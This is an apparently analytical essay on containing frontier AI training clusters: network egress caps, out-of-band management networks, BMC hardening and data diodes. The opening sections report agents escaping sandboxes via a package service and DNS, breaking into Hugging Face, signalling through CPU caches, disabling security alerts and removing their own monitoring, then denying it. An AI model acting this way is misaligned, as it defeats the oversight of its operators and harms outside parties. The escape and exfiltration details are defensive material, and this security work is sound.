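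According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May agents first got this service to pass their requests to the internet. They also left files there for one another, so agents that OpenAI intended to work alone could share what they had found. An internal team saw some of this in May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know how far it had gone. They rebuilt the service, removed exposed credentials and let testing resume. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through new flaws. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

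The agents could make the package service contact arbitrary internet addresses, so the firewall around it was evidently too permissive. Restricting the service to sites that publish packages would have made the flaws less useful. That restriction might not have protected Hugging Face, since an AI company could easily have allowed that site. OpenAI has since built network controls meant to ensure that taking over one job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

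After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the affected jobs one by one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs had resumed while the largest planned ones remained on hold.

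The second escape happened through name lookup on 20 September. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an agent in training that had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The agent's search tool returned nothing useful, and the network blocked its attempts to reach search engines directly. The agent then discovered that the sandbox's resolver forwarded queries to the outside, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

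OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* describes the alert as one of the highest priority. OpenAI had said in August that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule covered this run, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

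Afterwards, OpenAI blocked the path at two independent layers and restricted lookups to approved domains and record types. It also gave up training that model and paused frontier training for the rest of the month.

### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October without live internet access and announced the change on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its models now practice browsing, searching and using applications in an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages. They keep their browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorized.

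The cluster itself still has outside connections, because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor its experiments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face incident the company reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. The first three entries in the sample allow-list cover the same kinds of connection.

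OpenAI then red-teamed its own defenses. It gave teams of AI agents code and configuration details and had them attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, with goals such as reaching an outside server. OpenAI says the agents found "vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. It says it has patched software, tightened network restrictions and told the vendors.

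ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement from OpenAI, which adds that the agents found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from the company's monitors. That is good news, but it doesn't rule out a route that is hard to exploit, or an easy one that sets off an alarm. In September the alarm worked, but the model still stayed online for more than two hours.

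The statement also depends on the monitors continuing to work. Clubic reports that in early October, during ordinary internal coding tasks outside the training environment, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team and another removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. In a pilot review, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

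The red team also found problems that no allow-list can prevent. Agents escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to isolate them from the host computer. Agents on separate virtual machines also passed information to each other by changing the contents of a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long data took to load. A firewall can't block this covert channel because no packets cross the network. The channel doesn't lead off the site, but an agent with no outside connection could use it to pass data to an agent that has one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has added checks to its monitoring for attempts at this kind of collaboration.

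The agents also found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much web software, including Envoy, a proxy many companies run. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. An isolated site that mirrored every official release would still have had the flaw.

These findings are a strong argument for keeping fewer services, but they don't show that a site should remove its monitoring connections. Without alarms and logs, staff may not notice an escape by another route. One-way data diodes can carry the logs out, but authentication needs a reply from outside, so a local service is the better long-term solution for logins.

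### Limiting how fast data can leave

A cap on egress protects model weights because they are much larger than the logs and readings that an isolated cluster has to send. At 10 kbit/s, 1 TB of weights would take about 25 years to send out.

In practice the useful question is how much can leave before someone stops it. Turning the earlier transfer-time formula around gives the largest loss in bytes, L, for a cap of R bits per second and a link that stays up for T seconds:

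L = R × T / 8

The table applies this to the two and a half hours that the September run continued and to a leak that nobody notices for 30 days.

| Cap for the whole site | Most that can leave in 2.5 hours | Most that can leave in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kbit/s | 11 MB | 3.2 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 1.1 GB | 324 GB |
| 10 Mbit/s | 11 GB | 3.2 TB |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.1 TB | 324 TB |

With a cap of 10 Mbit/s, a thief who is caught within a few hours gets about 1% of a 1 TB model. If nobody notices for a month, the thief can copy the model three times. To keep the loss below 1% over a month, the cap has to be about 31 kbit/s. An operator who is unsure of catching a slow leak therefore needs a much lower cap, or a second limit on the total amount of data that may leave each week.

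The cap has to apply to the whole site, because 1,000 servers that may each send 1 Mbit/s can together send 1 Gbit/s. Many rate limiters also allow short bursts above the cap, so the burst size has to be added to L. The figure is meaningless if a storage circuit or management uplink bypasses the limiter.

A thief has half as much data to send if each parameter is stored in four bits instead of eight, usually with some loss of quality. The company's training code is far smaller than the weights. At 10 kbit/s, 10 MB of code would take a little over two hours to send.

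Caps suit a cluster that does only training much better than one that serves customers. A token, the unit of text that a model produces, takes roughly four bytes, so a cluster producing a million tokens a second for its users sends about 32 Mbit/s of text, before the overhead of web protocols. The cap would have to be at least that high for the service to work, and a terabyte could leave at that rate in less than three days. Partial isolation removes the customer traffic, so the operator can set the cap just above what the remaining connections normally use.

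A low cap can also delay or block the operator's alarms, because an intruder could fill the link with junk. Reserving part of the capacity for alarms prevents this. A link that runs at its limit for hours should also trigger an alarm.

A cap on egress does not stop short messages. At 10 kbit/s, 11 MB could leave during the September run's last two and a half hours, which is enough for about 11,000 messages of one kilobyte each. An agent could use them to ask a chatbot for help, send stolen passwords or direct an attack on another company. The cap also does not limit incoming data. To stop short messages, the operator has to restrict who can receive them, using the allow-list and the filters.

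This distinction affects how to read a security rating. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of protection against theft of the weights, but as the TechRadar article points out, those levels don't measure whether a particular sandbox will contain an agent. A lab could make its weights very hard to steal and still run agents that can attack outsiders.

A moderate bandwidth cap also doesn't reliably stop two sites from training a model together. The most common way of splitting a training run requires very high bandwidth because the sites exchange updates after every step. Other methods let each site work alone for many steps before exchanging a compressed update. For a model with 10 billion parameters and one byte per parameter, the update is 10 GB. Sending it once a day takes about 0.93 Mbit/s, which fits under a 1 Mbit/s cap. At 10 kbit/s, the same update would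 take 93 days. How well training works with so few exchanges depends on the method, but an authority that wants to stop shared training should cut the link between the sites rather than rely on slowing it.

### What working offline costs

Before the October announcement, people who knew the work doubted that a frontier lab could simply disconnect its models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes September posts by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who was tired of strangers telling him to unplug the models. He explained that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he still considered the problem solvable.

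Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger objection in an October interview with Fortune. He said an air gap around the data centers would practically require research teams to live inside them, in Iowa or wherever else they were. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, relying on a TechCrunch report, summarizes his view as "heavy overhead". Adler also questioned whether the security gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

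Engadget reports that OpenAI says training and "most evaluation" do not need the live internet. This doesn't really contradict Adler, because OpenAI cut the models off from the internet but kept the researchers' remote access. Clubic reports that the researchers still direct experiments remotely. OpenAI had resisted the idea of a strict air gap even before these incidents. In an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, it called "airgap" an underspecified term and said it preferred flexible network isolation that lets AI systems work offline.

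This compromise avoids the largest cost Adler identifies, moving the staff, but it keeps the connections in which the red team found many weaknesses. Whether an air gap is worth the extra expense depends on how well those connections withstand later models. Adler's objection is strongest for a lab where thousands of people change the system every day. A finished model doing one fixed job needs fewer people and fewer changes, and a week-long emergency doesn't require staff to relocate.

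Partial isolation is also expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had required substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has since had to build the offline world and reserve computing power for continuous red-teaming. The stored pages will become outdated unless someone refreshes them, and each refresh brings in new material from outside. Evaluations that need live websites still require separate arrangements.

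OpenAI is not the only company accepting these delays. The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Clubic reports that Anthropic went further and took all its internal evaluations offline. Either version weakens the objection to acting alone, since a lab loses less ground if its competitors accept similar delays.

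OpenAI confirmed the policy on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet, in addition to sandboxes and virtual machines. The company wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It has said it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it did not explain what those safeguards would be.

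## Keeping control through a separate management network

After the production links go down, staff still have to restart servers, correct router settings and watch temperatures. They do this over the out-of-band management network, which connects to the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and the control ports of switches and routers. This network has to keep working when everything around it has stopped. It also needs tighter security than any other network on the site, because whoever controls it can switch off or reprogram the machines.

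### From the operations room to a server

An administrator across the city may need to restart a server in an isolated cluster after it stops responding. She works at a computer that she uses only for administration. *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), a short guide from the US National Security Agency, recommends connecting such computers only to the management network. If she also read her email there, one malicious attachment could give an intruder a path to every server.

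Her connection runs over an access circuit to a management router at the site and then to the jump host, the hardened, logged machine that all administrators must go through. The jump host checks her identity, starts recording, and opens a second connection to the equipment she is allowed to control. That connection crosses the management switches to the server's BMC.

She reads the temperatures and the event log through the BMC, then opens the server's console, which shows what a monitor plugged into the machine would display. If the server has only lost its network settings, she can correct them there. A restart would erase its memory, so she first asks the investigators whether they need the contents. Then she uses the BMC to turn the power off and back on.

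To repair a broken switch or router, she would connect from the jump host to a console server, a box with many serial ports, each cabled to the control port of one device. A serial line carries plain characters and doesn't depend on the device's network settings, so she can repair a router that no packet can reach. Serial lines are also slow. At a common speed of 115,200 bits per second, sending 1 TB over one line would take more than two years.

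| Element | What it can do | What it must not be able to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's workstation | Open sessions on the jump host | The internet, email, any server or BMC directly |
| Access circuit and management routers | Carry encrypted sessions between the operations room and the site | The production network, the internet |
| Jump host | Check identity, record sessions, connect to permitted devices | The internet, the production network, devices outside the administrator's role |
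| Management switches | Pass traffic between the jump host and each device | Production switches |
| Console server | Give text access to switches, routers and servers | Anything except the jump host and its own serial lines |
| BMC | Control power, show the console, replace firmware, read sensors and logs | Other BMCs, the production network, the internet |

The US Defense Information Systems Agency's *Network Management Security Guidance At-a-Glance* (2017) explains that a true management port does not forward traffic passing through the device. If a device has no such port, staff have to use an ordinary one and configure it so that production and management traffic cannot mix. Cisco's *Out of Band Best Practices* (2025) suggests giving management ports no default route where feasible. Without a default route, packets are dropped if no other route matches their destination.

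### Separate cables or a shared network

An operator can give the management network its own cables and switches, or run it as a virtual network over the production equipment. In its 2020 guide, the NSA calls physical separation the most secure option but accepts virtual separation as a cheaper one for owners who have assessed the risks. Its main concern about the virtual version is that production machines might capture management traffic, or that management traffic might stray onto the production network. It recommends strong encryption, which hides the contents of any traffic that leaks but doesn't preserve management access if a shared switch fails.

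By December 2024 the advice was stricter. After hackers affiliated with China had broken into major telecommunications companies, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand told network engineers to use a management network that is physically separate from the one carrying operational data. Devices should accept management commands only from that separate network, which should also block lateral management connections so that an intruder who takes over one device can't use it to manage others.

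The agencies wrote this for telecommunications companies but say it may also suit other organizations with equipment on their own premises. The stricter rule seems right for an AI cluster because a virtual management network would run on the same equipment that staff reconfigure and shut down during an isolation. An intruder or AI agent may also already control some of that equipment.

NVIDIA's blueprint falls between the two designs, because its out-of-band network runs through the upper layer of switches as a virtual network. To meet the 2024 guidance, an operator would have to add separate switches at that layer. Management ports need only 1 Gbit/s, so these switches would probably cost little compared with the GPUs. Cisco suggests reusing retired production equipment that still has a support contract.

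Physically separating the management network achieves little if it shares a login server with the production network. The NSA warns that shared authentication or logging creates a "hop point", a server that an intruder can take over from the production network and use to enter the management network. It describes this as an overlooked flaw of virtual designs, but physical ones can have it too. Software that automatically restarts failed servers is another likely hop point, since it often runs on a machine connected to both networks.

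The word "dedicated" can also mislead. DISA counts certain carrier VPN services as dedicated links, although the carrier separates its customers' traffic by configuration. Cisco discourages using such services for management traffic. An inspector told that a site has a dedicated management circuit should ask whether the circuit has its own fiber.

### How Facebook and Rogers lost management access

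On 4 October 2021 Facebook (now Meta) accidentally disconnected all its data centers. A command meant to measure spare capacity on its backbone took down every backbone connection, and a bug kept an auditing tool from stopping the command (Facebook, 2021). Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centers and withdrew their own routes, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers.

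The engineers had lost both their normal access and their out-of-band access, and many of their internal tools failed without DNS. In its account, Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band network also went down. The company sent people to the data centers, but security measures delayed the repair by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. Facebook judged the slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*, by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, puts the outage at almost six hours.

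The Canadian telecommunications company Rogers had a longer outage, of about 26 hours, on 8 and 9 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's regulator, the CRTC, traces it to a filter that Rogers staff deleted from some routers at 4:43 a.m. Without the filter, those routers flooded the network's core with routing information, and within 15 minutes the core routers had crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service.

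Rogers's management network ran over the same core network that failed, so engineers lost remote access to the routers they needed to repair. The operations center had no backup link from another provider. Staff also relied on Rogers phones and struggled to reach each other until the company sent out SIM cards from competing networks, nearly five hours into the outage. Engineers had made several changes that night, and because they couldn't at first read the failed routers' error logs, they began by investigating the wrong change. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

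Xona Partners conclude that the lack of management access prolonged the Rogers outage, and Facebook's engineers could restore their backbone only after colleagues reached the equipment in person. The difference in outage length, six hours for Facebook and 26 for Rogers, doesn't measure the quality of the two management networks, because the faults were different and Rogers had more possible causes to sort through.

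Facebook and Rogers cut off their own networks by accident. An operator who isolates a cluster does so deliberately, and can therefore check beforehand whether a console session would survive the loss of every production router. Both companies had held emergency drills, but Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, and Rogers's drills had not revealed that it lacked backup links and phones.

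Rogers has since built a management network with its own core and bought out-of-band connections to its console equipment from other providers. CRTC's *Telecom* (2024) reports that Rogers confirmed it had implemented all the measures. Xona Partners also suggests satellite connections for the most important locations.

This advice suits a phone company, which wants to restore service as soon as possible and gains from every additional path. For an isolated cluster, every additional path is also another way out of it, and the operator can get much of the same reliability by duplicating equipment inside the building. Cisco recommends two management routers and two management switches at each site, with two power supplies on separate circuits for every device.

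### Four ways in after the cut

Administrators can work on site or connect over a private circuit, a cellular or satellite link, or a link that only someone on site can open. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Way in | Time before someone can act | What it depends on | External connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on site | Minutes if someone is on shift, otherwise hours | Doors, local logins, trained people | No |
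| Dedicated private circuit | Seconds | The carrier and the security of the operations room | Yes |
| Cellular or satellite link | Seconds to minutes | Radio reception and the network operator | Yes |
| Link opened by a person at the site | Minutes after someone reaches the cable | That person's judgment and the circuit behind the cable | Yes |

The last three are external connections, so the operator must include each one in the link inventory and on the allow-list, with an owner, an expiry date and a speed limit. This includes the hand-opened link, even while its cable is unplugged. A site with any of these connections live may be fully isolated, but it is not air-gapped. Cisco's paper uses the term more loosely. It calls for "air-gapped" management networks, but also describes how remote staff can enter them by VPN.

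Keeping staff on site is the safest option and the most expensive. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If sensitive commands require two people, the site needs at least nine staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Without a permanent shift, the delay depends on how long staff take to reach the site. Rogers staff took a little over two hours to reach their own operations center.

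A private circuit is the most convenient way in for everyday work, but it makes the cluster only as secure as the operations room at the other end. If that room also has an internet connection, an intruder who takes over a workstation there can use the administrator's access to reach the cluster. The circuit may also share a trench with the production fiber, so one digging accident could cut both. Cisco therefore recommends two physically separate routes for each management router.

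A cellular or satellite link doesn't depend on the fiber into the building. Cisco proposes LTE or 5G for reaching critical sites when both the normal and out-of-band links have failed, and suggests running the software that controls these links in a public cloud. A phone company might accept that arrangement, but it would make an isolated cluster depend on an outside service for emergency access. People also tend to forget about modems, and one that is always on is a permanent way out of the cluster.

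A management link that someone on site has to connect exposes the cluster for less time than a permanent one. An administrator phones the site, and the guard or technician there calls her back on a known number, checks the approval and plugs in a cable. A timer cuts the connection after two hours. If the link is capped at 100 kbit/s, which is plenty for typing commands, at most 90 MB can leave during the session. The same link left open for 30 days could leak 32 GB. The weakness is that the person on site may give in to a convincing caller, or forget to unplug the cable if the timer fails.

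When an AI agent may be active inside the cluster, the best arrangement is probably to keep staff on site, with a backup link that someone has to open by hand. When the operator trusts the cluster's software and the isolation will be long, a private circuit with a low cap on data transfer is more practical.

### What has to work inside the building

Administrators can't use even an intact management network if they can't log in to it, so the outside services in the inventory need local replacements. DISA lists servers for authentication, time and logs among the parts of a management network, and Cisco recommends keeping all supporting services dedicated to that network or at least reachable from within it.

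| Service | What happens if it is outside | What the site needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Nobody can log in to the jump host | A local login server and sealed emergency accounts |
| DNS | Tools can't find the machines they control | A local name server and a printed list of addresses |
| Clocks | Login codes and certificates fail, logs disagree | A local time source |
| Certificates | Encrypted connections fail when certificates expire | A local certificate authority |
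| Encryption keys | Restarted servers can't unlock their disks | A local key server and an offline copy of its keys |
| Door access | Staff can't reach the racks | A local badge system and physical keys |
| Cooling controls | Pumps run on old settings or stop | Local controllers with a manual override |

Some of these failures appear long after the cut. An ordinary computer clock can drift by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. Within a few weeks, the server's clock could differ enough from the administrator's device that login codes that change every 30 seconds start to fail. By the end of the three months in the Australian guidance, practically every 90-day certificate will have expired. Staff could therefore be locked out in the third month even if the site passed a one-day test.

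A running server with encrypted disks has already unlocked them and needs the key server only when it restarts. If isolation has cut the connection to a key server in another city, a restart erases the memory and leaves the disks unreadable until someone restores the connection. Administrators should test a restart on an unimportant server before they restart one that holds evidence.

The services also depend on one another. ZPE Systems describes an internal upgrade during which losing DNS also took down its login provider, management tools and door badge system. The company recovered through serial connections and a cellular link. It sells this kind of equipment and so benefits from the story, but the chain of failures is believable. The same problem arises when the login server runs as a virtual machine on the cluster and an administrator has to log in through it to restart it.

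After the Facebook outage, members of a mailing list for network engineers discussed how to get through a locked door. Jeff Shultz believed that Facebook's electronic access control had failed, which the company's own account doesn't mention. He advised keeping physical keys where people can get them without using the access system, and Jim deleskie (2021) replied that a fire axe also opens doors. Keeping a key in a sealed, logged cabinet costs almost nothing, but the cabinet must open without a badge.

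Cooling is the only item that can quickly damage the hardware if it fails. Its controllers should keep running safely when they lose contact with the cluster's management software, and a person on site should be able to run the pumps by hand. Staff also need a way to talk to each other and to the people who approve commands. Rogers's experience suggests using a phone service that doesn't run over the company's own network.

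### Why a BMC is also a danger

A BMC works even when its server is shut down, as SecurityWeek notes, as long as the machine still has power. It also monitors the server's startup firmware, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*.

An intruder who takes over a BMC gets the same control of the server as an administrator, and security software on the server may not notice. The NSA and CISA published guidance on hardening BMCs in June 2023. Intelligence Community News' *NSA and CISA release BMC hardening guide* quotes Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, warning that attackers can use the firmware to "remotely control a critical server while bypassing traditional security tools". CISA says a vulnerable BMC can give an intruder a foothold from which to run code before the operating system starts. Wiping the server's disks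 would not remove an intruder from the BMC. CISA also says organizations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network segmentation for these controllers.

In June 2025 CISA (2025) added a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware from AMI, to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting. Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw in March, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalog. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login check, and Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) reports that AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10. NIST's record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives a deadline of 16 July, three weeks after the listing, to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product.

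An isolated cluster could easily miss such a deadline because its machines don't receive updates. The operator needs a list of the firmware version on every BMC, and someone outside the site to compare it with new warnings. Staff can then bring in the fix, check its signature and install it over the management network. Waiting is risky because an AI agent inside the cluster might be able to reach the BMCs, even though no outsider can.

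According to Censys, the MegaRAC flaw involves the Redfish Host Interface. Redfish is a standard way of controlling servers through web requests, and the host interface connects a server's own operating system to its BMC. Software that takes over a server could use such a connection to attack the BMC, then look for a way into the management network from there. The management network's access circuit leads out of the building, so a weak BMC could undo the cluster's isolation.

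The operator has to break this chain in two places, starting with the path from the server to its BMC. If the cluster's software can do without the host interface, staff can turn it off or restrict it to harmless readings. Some BMCs can also share the server's ordinary network port. Staff should turn that option off and use the separate management port. Nobody should type a management password on a cluster server, where hostile software could record it.

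The second is the path from one BMC to another. A GB200 cluster with 9,216 GPUs has 128 racks and therefore at least 3,456 BMCs. If all of them can contact each other, there are almost six million pairs, and one infected controller can attack the rest. Switches can restrict each BMC's port to traffic with the jump host or a management server, which leaves 3,456 permitted connections per jump host or management server. Censys warns that traditional network controls offer little protection once an attacker has taken over a BMC. This is true for the server that BMC controls, but the port restrictions can still protect the other machines.

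The NSA recommends managing the most critical devices, such as the edge routers, only through serial connections or console switches. A serial cable doesn't carry network packets, so the NSA says a compromised device can't use it to reach other devices on the management network. That may be slightly overstated, since a flaw in the console server's software could still provide a path, but a serial connection gives an attacker far less to exploit than a network connection does.

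These restrictions concentrate control in the machines that can still reach every BMC. An operator can limit the damage if one is compromised by giving each group of racks its own management server and passwords. The NSA recommends at least two management hosts anyway, in case one fails.

### Credentials, approval and recording

Administrators need separate accounts for the management network, protected by a hardware key as well as a password. CISA and its partners say that the login server for network equipment should not be linked to the company's main identity system. But Cisco recommends connecting VPN logins to a central directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, because that makes users easier to manage and audit. CISA's advice is better for an isolated cluster, because a link to the company directory adds an outside dependency and would let anyone who takes over the directory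 create an administrator account.

Each BMC should have its own password, so that a stolen password gives access to only one machine. A vault on the management network has to store all 3,456 passwords and release them one at a time. The agencies allow local accounts on network devices only for emergencies. They advise changing the password after every use and verifying that the use was authorized.

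Under two-person approval, one administrator requests a command and another must approve it before the jump host passes it on. The NSA recommends something similar for changes to the management network itself, telling operators to identify by job title who must approve a change and who carries it out. An AI cluster should go further and require a second person's approval to open an external link, replace firmware, delete logs or cut the power to a machine that may hold evidence. One administrator should be able to close a link alone, because a mistaken closure is easy to reverse and a delay could be harmful.

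The approver has to judge each command by what it could do, even if earlier commands went well. Rogers first rated its network upgrade as high risk, but its rating system lowered the risk after the early phases succeeded. By the sixth phase, deleting the filter was rated low risk and didn't require senior approval or a laboratory test. Facebook's safeguard was an automatic audit, and Johnny Young, a former IBM cloud security expert, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for one such tool to be a single point of failure. A second person can also miss mistakes, but is unlikely to miss the same ones as a faulty audit tool.

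In an outage the approver may be unreachable, as many Rogers staff were. The site therefore needs two authorized people on each shift, or an emergency procedure that lets one person act and alerts the others. Someone should review every use of the emergency procedure, because routine use would defeat the approval rule.

The jump host records the commands that administrators type, the screens they see and the files they transfer. For this to work, the administrator's connection has to end at the jump host, which then opens a second one to the equipment. If the jump host only forwards an encrypted tunnel, the recording will show that a session took place but not what happened in it. The recordings should go to a separate machine that the administrators can't alter, and the console server should keep its own log in case someone plugs in a laptop and bypasses the jump host. Cameras and the door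 log can cover anyone working directly at the rack.

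## Getting monitoring data and evidence out

People outside an isolated cluster may still need data from it. Operators want live readings of power, temperature and faults to keep the machines safe. Security staff want logs of logins, blocked connections and changed settings. Investigators want forensic evidence, such as traffic captures, device configurations and memory images (copies of a machine's entire memory at one moment). The readings are small and urgent, while the evidence is very large and can usually wait, so sending everything over one link makes little sense.

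### How much data there is

The table shows estimated data volumes for a cluster of 9,216 GPUs in 128 racks, with 3,456 BMCs and about 4,000 devices that write logs. The rates are assumptions, and an operator should replace them with measurements.

| Data | Assumption | Arithmetic | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live readings | Each BMC sends 50 readings of 16 bytes every 10 seconds | 3,456 × 50 × 16 / 10 = 276 kB/s | 24 GB a day |
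| Security logs | Each device writes two 500-byte entries a second | 4,000 × 2 × 500 = 4 MB/s | 346 GB a day |
| Device configurations | Each device has 100 kB of settings | 4,000 × 100 kB | 400 MB per copy |
| Traffic captures | Two 100 Gbit/s uplinks run at 20% in both directions | 2 × 2 × 20 Gbit/s = 10 GB/s | 864 TB a day |
| Memory images | Each rack has 75 TB of memory | 128 × 75 TB | 9,600 TB per copy |

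The readings need a link of about 2.2 Mbit/s, and the logs need about 32 Mbit/s before compression. Copying all the memory at 100 Gbit/s would take almost nine days, and its contents would keep changing during the copy. Investigators therefore have to choose a few servers to copy. Each of the 18 servers in a rack holds about 4.2 TB of memory, which takes under six minutes to copy at that speed.

Safety should not depend on the link that carries the readings out. The US standards institute NIST describes two accidents that began with routine software updates in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). At the Hatch nuclear plant in 2008, a computer restarted after an update and reset data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours. At NASA, a restart after a patch stopped the software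 controlling a large engineering oven and interfered with its alarm. The resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware and went undetected for 3.5 hours. An isolated cluster's local alarms and cooling controls should therefore report a missing reading as a separate fault instead of treating it as a zero.

### How a data diode works

A data diode enforces one-way flow in hardware, commonly with a single optical fiber that has a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. No software setting can make the detector send light back, so a configuration mistake can't restore two-way communication, which the NCSC gives as the benefit of a diode.

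Most network software fails across a diode because it waits for replies. A TCP sender requests a connection and sends no data until the receiver accepts. Across a diode the acceptance never arrives, so the request times out. Even with an open connection, TCP sends only a limited amount of data before waiting for an acknowledgement. TLS, one of the encryption methods CISA recommends for logs going to another site, also begins with a two-way exchange. Staff can instead install the receiver's public key on the sending side beforehand and encrypt the logs with it.

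Engineers get around the missing replies by putting a proxy on each side:

1. A log server inside the cluster opens an ordinary TCP connection to the sending proxy, which acknowledges the data itself.
2. The sending proxy divides the data into numbered packets, adds a checksum to each, and sends them using UDP, a protocol that doesn't wait for replies.
3. The receiving proxy discards damaged packets, puts the rest in order and rebuilds the data.
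4. It then opens a new TCP connection to a log server outside.

OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) describes the same arrangement for industrial sites, where the receiving side writes to a copy of the plant's database. Office software reads the copy and never contacts the original.

The sending proxy can't detect whether a packet arrived or whether the receiver is falling behind, so it has to send at a fixed rate that the receiver can comfortably handle and allow for losses in advance. The simplest way to allow for losses is to send everything more than once. If the link loses a fraction p of packets at random and the proxy sends each one k times, the chance of losing every copy of a packet is pᵏ. Suppose 1 GB of logs fills a million packets and one packet in 10,000 goes missing. Sending each packet once leaves about 100 gaps, while sending it twice reduces the chance of any gap to about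 1% but uses twice the capacity. Losses often come in bursts, so the proxy should wait a few seconds before sending the second copy.

Error correction adds less traffic than sending every packet twice. For every 100 data packets, the proxy can calculate 10 repair packets so that any 100 of the 110 are enough to rebuild the originals. This adds 10% to the traffic instead of 100%. If too many packets are lost, the receiver can detect the gap from the packet numbers, and someone outside can phone the site to ask for the missing block. The site has to keep its own copy for this, because an acknowledgement from the sending proxy doesn't prove that anything reached the other side.

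### What a diode protects

An outbound diode guarantees that no command, reply or software enters the cluster by that path. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance explains that a diode protects the integrity of the sending side and the confidentiality of the receiving side. An AI cluster sending out its logs is the sending side, so the diode does not stop its model weights from leaking out.

The NCSC similarly says that a diode "solely ensures data directionality" and lacks the other safeguards of a cross domain solution, a set of controls that manages and checks data passing between networks with different levels of trust. It also advises against installing a diode in each direction and letting software on the trusted side manage the exchange. Adding a return diode to carry acknowledgements recreates the two-way link.

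Data from the cluster can also harm the computers that receive it. The NCSC warns that software that reads untrusted data may have vulnerabilities, and it expects a cross domain design to check the data's structure in hardware before the software reads it. In an AI incident, data from the cluster is untrusted. An agent that can write log entries might exploit a flaw in the outside log server, or mislead an AI model that the security team uses to read the logs. The receiving server should therefore have no internet access and no control over other equipment.

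NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is meant for any organization that expects targeted attacks from people who can find and combine new vulnerabilities. A frontier AI lab fits that description. The diode needs a locked room, because anyone who can reach the cables can bypass it. The Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority's *Data Diode Standard Template* restricts physical access to authorized administrators.

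### Other ways to get the data

| Method | When outsiders get the data | Network path into the cluster? | Most that could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound diode | Within seconds | No | Whatever fits through at full speed |
| Storage on site | When they visit | No | Whatever a visitor can carry out |
| Removable media | After hours or days | No, but a returning drive can bring in malicious software | A full drive per trip |
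| Fixed-format summaries over a diode | Within minutes | No | A few kilobytes a day |
| Two-way log service behind a firewall | Within seconds | Yes | Whatever the firewall and speed cap allow |

A two-way log service is the easiest to run. TCP resends lost packets and acknowledges the data that arrives. But replies come back into the cluster, and the log software may have flaws like those OpenAI's red team found.

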